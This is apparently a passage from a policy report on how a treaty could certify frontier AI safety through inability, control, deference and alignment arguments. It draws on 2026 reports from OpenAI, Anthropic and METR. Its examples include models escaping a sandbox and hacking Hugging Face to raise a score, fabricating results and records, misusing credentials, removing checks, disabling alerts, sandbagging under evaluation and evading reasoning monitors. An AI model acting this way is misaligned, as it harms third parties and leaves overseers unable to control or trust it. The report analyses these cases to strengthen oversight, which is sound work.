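The record is clearest for cyberattacks. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* of 19 November 2025, OpenAI judged that programming model to be very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that its models would reach High in the near future. OpenAI made the same judgment about the next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

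On 5 February 2026, 78 days after the prediction, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the same day that the model "hits" High. Only Altman presented the capability as demonstrated. A treaty would have to specify whether its rules apply when a capability has been demonstrated or when it cannot be ruled out.

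The judgment on the next level, Critical, came faster. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September, 25 days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold.

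OpenAI's tests in between show why it is easier for testers to demonstrate an ability than to rule it out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in one widely used piece of browser software. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate sessions with experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a file. One working attack demonstrates an ability, but testers need hundreds of failures to bound a success rate at 1%.

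OpenAI treated the inability argument as over once it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, without waiting for a demonstration of the ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored all the model's work with tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, partly because Astra might be Critical and partly because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered.

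A treaty could not count on the High level to give years of warning before Critical. OpenAI stopped being able to rule out High in February and Critical 183 days later. Fist, Khan and colleagues put the doubling time for cyber capability at five months in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If that rate applies here, cyber capability grew only about 2.3-fold between the two dates.

Anthropic's wording for its own models is less clear. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the company says it sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. This reports an absence of evidence, and to support an inability argument Anthropic would also have to show that its tests would have found the ability if the model had it. A treaty body should ask for that in every case, because a poor test can also find no sign of an ability.

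### Biological and chemical weapons

In biology, testers can spend years unable to demonstrate an ability or rule it out. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It then treated GPT-5 and its successors, including GPT-5-Codex, as having reached that threshold. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an online essay about AI "red lines", quotes OpenAI's admission for one release that it had no definitive evidence that the models could provide such help.

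The laboratory trial with 153 participants, described earlier, found no significant effect from models of mid-2025, around the time OpenAI adopted this precaution. Those models may have been unable to help novices in practice, in which case the inability argument could no longer be supported even though its conclusion was still true. But the trial was too small to re-establish the argument, and it provides little evidence about the stronger models that followed.

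By November 2026 OpenAI had dropped the hedge. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its finding that both new models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. He also reports that their scores on the tests at that level fell slightly. A score can fall because a model is weaker or because it recognises the test and holds back. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so a reviewer can't assume that the lower scores mean a weaker model.

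Anthropic uses two levels. CB-1 covers help with weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. The company treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 and gives them extra safeguards, but it has not yet placed any of them, including Claude Opus 5, at CB-2. For Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, Anthropic called the decision not to place it at CB-2 "a much less clear judgement than for previous models", as quoted by jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI.

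Evidence from later models leaves the line just as unclear. In a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of experts had 16 hours to complete demanding scientific projects with the model, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

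Anthropic had good reasons not to place the model at CB-2. No report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but points out that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. The verdict stayed the same even though the time saved rose by nearly 80%. That may be right, but an inspector from another country could not have predicted it from a written rule.

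OpenAI's newest biology tests also cover more than help for novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In others, it has to invent methods in computational biology and carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. These tests come closer to measuring the skills needed to make a new weapon, but OpenAI calls the first two exploratory, and 21 results are too few to rule much out. Even in a pass-or-fail test, 21 failures out of 21 would leave a success rate of up to 13% possible.

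At both companies, the inability argument no longer holds for known weapons. It still holds for new ones, but it rests on experts' judgement that the models make too many mistakes.

### AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could lead to other dangerous abilities sooner, so developers test for it separately. Anthropic asks whether the model can substitute for its research staff and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It answered no to both for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

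Neither question has an easy test. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated evaluations for autonomy, meaning it scored too well for the results to rule anything out. The company then asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said no and five said probably or yes, according to a comment on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, and Anthropic interviewed only those five again. Checking only the answers that would have triggered the threshold biases the result towards a finding of inability.

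METR, which also produces the time-horizon figures, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but a treaty should not let one party do so alone.

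METR also reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

That review was part of a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published alongside it on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main measure, a benchmark index, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5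 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that this was about 80% of the total. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the interval and 2.4 at the top. Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so METR's evidence doesn't settle whether the company has crossed it.

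The true figure may be lower. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. However, progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research.

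Researchers have read the same evidence differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration looks already crossed. Days after METR's report, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, and Mowshowitz argues that nobody could be confident of that. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

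If Anthropic had applied the rule that OpenAI used for Astra, the inability argument would have lapsed here too. Anthropic instead requires its measures to show a sustained doubling, so the argument stands until someone demonstrates the ability. A lapse would mean that the company needs a different argument for why the risk is low, not that the models are about to cause a catastrophe. METR itself rated the risk as low in July.

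METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported in its document for Claude Haiku 5.5, partly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. A treaty that required testing only of released products would therefore miss the systems that matter most for this harm.

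Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In September 2026 it reported a share of 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. The index can't show how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, but Claude also helps with work that people lead, which the index leaves out. In informal polls, employees said the strongest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

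OpenAI has been more willing to say that its own models have reached a capability threshold. In February 2026 it judged GPT-5.3-Codex to be below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Nine months later it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, but the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the threshold.

### Tests that stop measuring

For long unsupervised tasks, the inability argument may become unavailable because testers lack adequate tests. METR judged Claude Mythos 5 likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, according to jc-aiwiki. But METR said in May 2026 that its time-horizon measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, and in June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. If a treaty set a 40-hour threshold, testers could clear a system with a five-hour time horizon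 but could not reliably tell a 20-hour system from a 50-hour one.

Saturated tests do not show that a system is dangerous, and one reader of *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* plausibly objects that a model can do extremely well on benchmarks and still be far from posing an existential threat. But a developer who wants to rely on inability needs a test that a dangerous system would pass and its own system fails. The parties should therefore require a supply of harder tests, and treat an ability as not ruled out once systems score near the maximum on the existing ones.

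Testing could become an impractical way to show that an AI system cannot manipulate people, even while that is still true. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that a developer could show inability by establishing with 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if attempts are independent, this takes about 4,600 consecutive failures on every task, and realistic tests need human participants.

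### How long the argument lasts

If ability grows at a steady rate, a developer can estimate when its inability argument will expire. Let *d* be the time that ability takes to double. The argument ends when measured ability, multiplied by the hidden-ability factor, reaches the threshold, so the time left is

life = *d* × log₂(*T* ÷ (*M* × *h*))

A hypothetical system manages 12-hour tasks, the threshold is 40 hours, and the doubling time is four months. The threshold is 3.33 times the measured ability. If testers have missed nothing (*h* = 1), that is 1.74 doublings away, so the argument lasts about 7 months. If they missed a factor of two, only 0.74 doublings remain, or about 3 months. If they missed a factor of four, the argument expired about a month ago.

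Each doubling of *h* brings forward the point at which inability can no longer be shown by one doubling time, however high the threshold. The total, *d* × log₂(*h*), is also how long systems stay in the range where testers can neither clear them nor demonstrate the ability. If *h* is two and the doubling time is four months, that is four months. Astra spent 25 days in this range, but OpenAI was running more tests on the same model, so this doesn't show how fast ability grows.

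The result also depends heavily on *d*. Fist and colleagues set *d* at seven months for software development, which would extend the lives in the example to about 12 months and 5 months. If development were 1.9 times faster than the four-month rate, the lives would shrink to about 3.7 months and 1.6 months. The 3-month life would also shrink, to a little over 2 months, if models became better at recognising tests and *h* doubled every year.

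Measurement limits can further shorten the time for which the argument holds. If a scale is unreliable above 16 hours, the successors of a 12-hour system pass that limit in less than two months at the four-month rate. After that, inspectors can no longer get a reliable value for *M*.

The formula describes successive generations of models. A single finished model improves more slowly, through better tools, prompts and further training, so its certificate may last longer. Either way, a treaty should require the developer to state its figures for *T*, *M*, *h* and *d*, and the certificate should expire on the date calculated from them. If the parties disagree about *h*, they can at least calculate how many months apart their expiry dates are.

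### Predictions from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues predicted that inability arguments were unlikely to be the main focus of safety cases in the long run, because systems would eventually cross dangerous thresholds if progress continued. They worried that developers did not yet have established methods for supporting any other kind of argument, and that the stakes would be higher by the time they needed one. Their prediction had come true for cyberattacks by February 2026.

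Dassanayake and colleagues went further in 2025, expecting both inability and control arguments to fail for sufficiently advanced systems. That would leave only arguments from trustworthiness, for which they considered the existing evidence insufficient. They thought inability arguments still worked for advanced manipulation, since systems of the time were probably incapable of it. But they observed that control arguments also depend on a limit to ability. A red team playing the part of the AI system has to attack at least as well as the system would, and that becomes hard to show once the system is as capable as human experts.

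The first half of their claim fits the record for cyberattacks. The second half is mostly a forecast, since developers have only recently begun to depend on containment and monitoring. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning, which is some evidence for the forecast.

Both papers describe inability as ending at the moment a system crosses a threshold. In practice, developers have often spent months unable to say whether a system had crossed it, revising thresholds and using up their tests in the meantime. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* criticizes how capability arrives and people then argue about definitions. Dassanayake and colleagues also warned that abilities often emerge suddenly. At least in cybersecurity, however, OpenAI anticipated the High level 78 days ahead.

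### Keeping systems below the line

A supporter of caps can reply that all these arguments expired because developers kept building stronger systems. If states stopped developers at a low enough level, the premise of the inability argument would stay true. Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines prompted part of *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, makes a similar point in a comment on it. He wants red lines to be rules for developers, such as limits on training computation, rather than alarms that go off when someone detects a dangerous ability.

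The reply is correct and avoids most disputes over measurement, but such a cap has to be low. Suppose the parties want inability to hold for two years without revising the cap, with a 40-hour threshold and a hidden-ability factor of two. If permitted systems kept doubling in ability every four months, then by the formula the cap would have to start at about 19 minutes.

A limit on computation would slow that growth. By the estimate in the previous section, progress would continue at about 40% of its earlier pace if algorithms improve threefold a year. If time horizons slowed in proportion, they would double about every ten months, and the cap could start at nearly four hours. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the cap would have to start at about an hour and forty minutes. Time horizons may not slow in proportion, but all three figures are well below the 12 hours in the example.

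For some harms, such a cap would have to be set below the capabilities of existing models. According to OpenAI's judgements, a cap that preserved inability for serious cyberattacks would allow nothing stronger than GPT-5.2-Codex, which several generations of the company's models have since surpassed. States could order companies to stop offering the stronger models, but they could not recall copies of any model whose weights have been published or stolen.

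The parties would also give up the help that stronger models can offer defenders. After Astra found the two unknown flaws, OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers, who could then fix them. A cap low enough to prevent Astra from attacking would also have prevented it from finding those flaws.

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. They want any intervention to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to let existing AI keep spreading through the economy, and to avoid putting cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. A low general cap does badly on the first test because it forbids a system's harmless uses along with its dangerous ones. It meets the third only if every country with advanced AI obeys it.

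They would prefer to set thresholds for automated AI research and, once a company exceeds one, give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. That would be much less burdensome than a low cap. But someone has to establish that the company has exceeded the threshold, and when METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, its estimate was a range with the threshold in the middle. States that choose thresholds need to decide beforehand what happens when evaluators can't rule out that a company has exceeded one.

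## Relying on controls or on AI advisers

Once testers can no longer rule out that a system has dangerous capabilities, its developer usually makes a control argument, claiming that the system cannot cause a catastrophe while certain measures are in place. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, when it kept developing the model and cited isolation, monitoring and alignment training instead of inability.

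### A claim about a place

Clymer and colleagues give the example of AI systems that could develop a weapon of mass destruction if they had unrestricted internet access, but cannot because monitoring prevents it. Since the systems still have this ability, the argument holds only where the control measures are in place. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore cannot use this argument.

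A certificate based on control has to describe the whole system in which a model is deployed, which Clymer and colleagues call a macrosystem. Their example includes millions of running copies of GPT-4 and the contractors who review flagged outputs. If the company dismissed half the contractors, it would need a new argument even though the model had not changed.

Gaps in coverage matter as much as the quality of each measure. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and inference with tools. Even if the monitoring worked well where it was applied, it could not have supported a claim about the whole company.

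The measures also have to remain sufficient as AI systems become more capable. The hazard that a nuclear containment building is designed for stays much the same between inspections, but AI developers replace their models with stronger ones every few months, so success at containing one model is weak evidence that a developer can contain the next.

Developers usually answer this with layers, so that one measure catches what another misses. The chance that harm gets through two layers is

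P(harm) = P(isolation fails) × P(monitoring misses it, given that isolation failed)

Suppose, for illustration, that isolation fails in one run in 1,000 and monitoring misses one escape in 20. Harm then gets through in one run in 20,000, a chance of about 5% over 1,000 runs. But a system able enough to escape may also be better than average at avoiding notice. If monitoring misses half of escapes, the chance over 1,000 runs rises to 39%. A reviewer should therefore ask how well the monitoring works against systems that have already beaten the isolation, which is much harder to test than its general performance.

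### Isolation, monitoring and review at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents, according to OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page. The developer should write a structured safety argument before a run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the argument, and each can veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains. The managers responsible for the run also answer for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

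The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the measures the argument should rest on. Developers should isolate models in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and attack these with partly trained models to find gaps. They should keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and use live monitoring that alerts a person on call and can pause the run. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that score it, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning from overseers.

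The guidelines do not cover use inside the company or release to the public. OpenAI also called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

By November OpenAI had made part of this compulsory for itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, and that a central system called Control Room can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, the models it covers stop producing output. The rules are sensible, but nobody outside the company can yet judge how well they work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many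 alerts were false.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies heavily on isolation and keeps frontier models off the live internet. Once employees start using a model, they may give it access to the internet and the company's code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and live monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

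Isolation works best when the model is least useful. By release, much of the safety case depends on how the model is inclined to behave, so a treaty that accepts a control argument for training should not assume the same evidence covers deployment.

A review before each stage can also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught and that appeared when staff began limited use of a long-running model. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A treaty should give reviewers the same power to send a system back a stage.

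Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's September list is good, but in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubts that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also like developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if the safeguards stop it. Treaty drafters should adopt that suggestion, because a blocked attempt shows that the system's good conduct already depends on the controls. Reviewers who count only successful escapes will learn this only after the controls have failed.

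Only OpenAI employees hold vetoes under OpenAI's guidelines. In September the company proposed international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It did not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models, and governments would decide whether to adopt them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The proposals could supply much of a control standard's content, but the parties would still have to decide who can refuse a certificate.

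### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's extra monitoring uses computation equal to roughly 20% of the inference computation it covers, though this varies widely between kinds of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say what share of its total computation it monitors. If it monitored half, the overall figure would be about 10%.

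If monitoring adds the full 20% to the computation needed, a developer with fixed hardware gets about 83% as much work done as a rival that doesn't monitor. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, about six weeks of growth would make up the difference. These figures overstate the disadvantage, because only monitored inference needs the extra computation.

Six weeks is a small burden for detecting a dangerous escape. That helps drafters, because a state would find it hard to defend refusing to monitor over so short a time. But the burden recurs for as long as the monitoring runs, and a state could drop the monitoring without its rivals noticing. Pauses may be more burdensome. After its two-week pause in August, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for another 11 days in September.

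### What the Hugging Face incident shows about containment

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a higher test score. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI then traced it to its own models, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. A certifying body that relied on the developer's word would have believed the containment was working until Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

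Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to calling the models "rogue", because OpenAI had directed them to do the task. She may be right about the word, but her point makes the incident more worrying for a control argument. Such an argument has to show that containment would hold against models trying to escape, and here it failed against models that were only trying to do well on a test.

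OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, which testers must do to measure the full ability. Safety during the tests therefore depended more on containment. Any treaty that requires thorough elicitation will create the same situation, so the developer or inspecting body needs a control argument for the tests themselves, even if it hopes to show inability.

The second failure came on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI described its stricter controls, when a model in training gained limited internet access. This time monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room,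 которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. Isolation failed twice in under three months, and monitoring limited the damage the second time. OpenAI now says that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone, and these two failures support that.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI built the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what the activity looked like, and because recorded agents cannot change their behaviour in response to a new monitor.

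The replay does help a drafter to see what a control argument needs. Monitoring prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time from escape to harm

Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they must pause the work. Stopping the model takes 35 seconds, so the total is just over an hour, against more than 30 hours in July. Nobody has measured how quickly that margin shrinks. If the time a system needs after escaping halved every four months, it would fall from 30 hours to one in about 20 months. Some harms, such as copying out sensitive data, might already take much less than 30 hours. Automatic stops would shorten the response but make the decision depend on the monitor.

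That monitor is another AI model. At OpenAI, AI reviewers examine suspicious activity, and AI investigators decide whether a person needs to see it. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards improve along with the systems they contain. This is the best answer to the worry that systems will become too capable for their controls. But if people cannot check the defending models' work, they are trusting one AI system's judgement that another is safe, which is a deference argument.

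### Trusting an adviser

A developer making a deference argument has to show that an AI adviser judges safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers and always gives its honest judgement. Clymer and colleagues therefore require a separate alignment argument for the adviser before anyone relies on it. A capable but dishonest adviser is worse than none, because it could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

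Deference to AI advisers has some advantages. Inspectors can question an AI adviser ten thousand times, or have it judge the same case twice with no memory of its first judgment, which they cannot do with a human expert. An adviser that only answers questions may also be easier to certify than the system it judges, which might act on its own for weeks.

Testing the adviser is difficult, though. Inspectors could give it both safe systems and ones they have deliberately made unsafe, and count how many of the unsafe ones it clears. Even if it clears none of 60 unsafe ones, it could still clear up to 4.9% of such systems, by the calculation used earlier for runs of failures. More importantly, inspectors can plant only faults they understand, and people need an adviser to find the ones they don't. The adviser might also recognise the test and behave honestly only during it.

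Two rival states face a further problem because both must accept the same verdict for a certificate. If one state supplies the adviser, the other has to rule out that it was trained to favour the supplier's systems. The other state would want to examine the weights, but an adviser good enough to judge the strongest systems may be among the strongest itself, and the supplier will not want to hand it over. Both states would also need proof that the adviser they examined is the one giving the verdicts.

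Each state could use its own adviser instead, and a system would pass only if both approved. Each government could then veto a system for reasons unrelated to safety. Agreement between the two advisers would be some evidence that a system is safe, but if both were trained on similar data, they might miss the same fault. A state that wants to rely on deferring to an AI adviser therefore has to persuade its rival to trust the same one, or accept a political rule such as dual approval.

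AI advisers can still be useful to rival states that do not trust each other. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case", the argument that a system is dangerous, alongside its safety case. One state's AI could write the risk case against the other's system. If it finds a specific fault that human inspectors can reproduce, they do not need to trust the AI. If it finds no fault, the inspectors should not treat that as evidence that the system is safe.

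### For how long

A treaty could accept control arguments for a limited time, but not indefinitely while systems keep getting stronger. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case cover a fixed period, after which regulators reassess it, and that auditors revoke a certificate if new evidence undermines it. A certificate based on a control argument should name the system, the location and the control measures, and last months rather than years. It should lapse at once if the developer replaces the model with a stronger one, or if an escape shows that a measure has failed.

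It should also lapse when monitorability, meaning how reliably overseers can detect unsafe behaviour from a system's reasoning and actions, falls below an agreed level. OpenAI made a similar proposal on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose that focus because it finds that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

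The same proposal would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and the limits could change as confidence in alignment grows. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. In this report's terms, the limits are a cap with a relaxation condition, placed above a series of control arguments. OpenAI has not said how anyone would enforce them. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, the measure of text prediction described earlier. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures, and that outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

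Combining a cap with controls is still sounder than relying on controls alone. If a cap stops systems from getting stronger, the controls don't have to keep pace with them, and a control standard could last much longer. Attackers would still improve their tools, and each new weakness in the containment would need repair, but security engineers already know how to manage those problems.

Deference to AI advisers should not be a standard for approval at present, even a temporary one. Before two rivals could rely on an adviser, they would have to agree on a test of whether an AI system is trustworthy and apply it to the adviser.

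## Writing a rule that rests on alignment

Control arguments depend more on alignment as a system approaches release, and deference arguments depend on it from the start. A treaty that accepts either argument for dangerous systems therefore needs a way to judge alignment.

### What the developer has to establish

An alignment argument has three steps: the system behaved as intended in tests, the tests were enough like real use for the result to carry over, and the good behaviour will last even if people later train the system further, steal it or try to trick it.

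Testing can establish only the first step, and large samples establish it less firmly than they seem to. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI found that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, and the acts included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI called the absolute number low, but a million tasks at that rate would produce about 2,500 such acts.

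OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. Even if a future model completed 54,000 tasks without a flag, its true rate of serious misbehaviour could still be 1 in 18,000, or about 55 per million tasks, by the earlier rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of tries). People might accept that rate from a system that can only delete files, but not from one that can design a pathogen.

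Clymer and colleagues name two threats to the second step: distribution shift, when real use differs from the tests, and black swans, the rare disastrous inputs mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a small example of a failure that a tester would struggle to foresee. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to include monitoring notifications.

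The third step has to cover hostile users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The model's resistance rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 18 tries at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can automate 330 tries. Resistance can also fall again. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well, which led the company to adjust what they refuse.

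If a model is stolen, an alignment argument fails at once, but an inability argument holds until someone improves the model. An alignment certificate should therefore cover a model only while a named developer holds it. OpenAI encrypts Astra's stored weights and restricts access to them, and a certifier should inspect those measures as part of the alignment argument. Later improvement threatens both kinds of argument, because it can change how a well-behaved model tends to act as well as what it can do.

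### Evidence a certifier could ask for

Behavioural tests are the obvious starting point. OpenAI's fixed tests check for known faults, such as attacking systems outside the assigned task. OpenAI also monitors models at work, which covers more situations, but monitors miss some misconduct, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one sees what the model would have done next. OpenAI also runs AI auditors that keep changing tasks and environments to see whether a model will misbehave. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

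Auditing suits a treaty well because inspectors from another country can reproduce each fault without trusting whoever found it. When auditors find no faults, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched, so the developer should have to state how much computation the auditors used.

Misbehaviour can also make tests of ability unreliable. When METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol its software tasks, the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, Transformer reports. At a four-month doubling time, the earlier formula for the life of an inability argument converts this 24-fold gap into about a year and a half. So even a state that prefers inability arguments needs some evidence of alignment.

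A monitor can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues compared sixteen safety arguments and ranked the one based on written reasoning among the most promising. That argument has since weakened. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The company has seen no sign that models hide coded messages in their reasoning, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

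This complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of one model's misconduct and 40% of the next model's. If each model commits 100 bad acts, flags fall from 80 to 40 although behaviour has not improved. OpenAI's evidence does not show that its monitors got that much worse, since the evasion appeared largely in tests where OpenAI told the model to evade them. But a certifier should not treat a drop in flags as progress without separate evidence of what share of misconduct the monitors catch.

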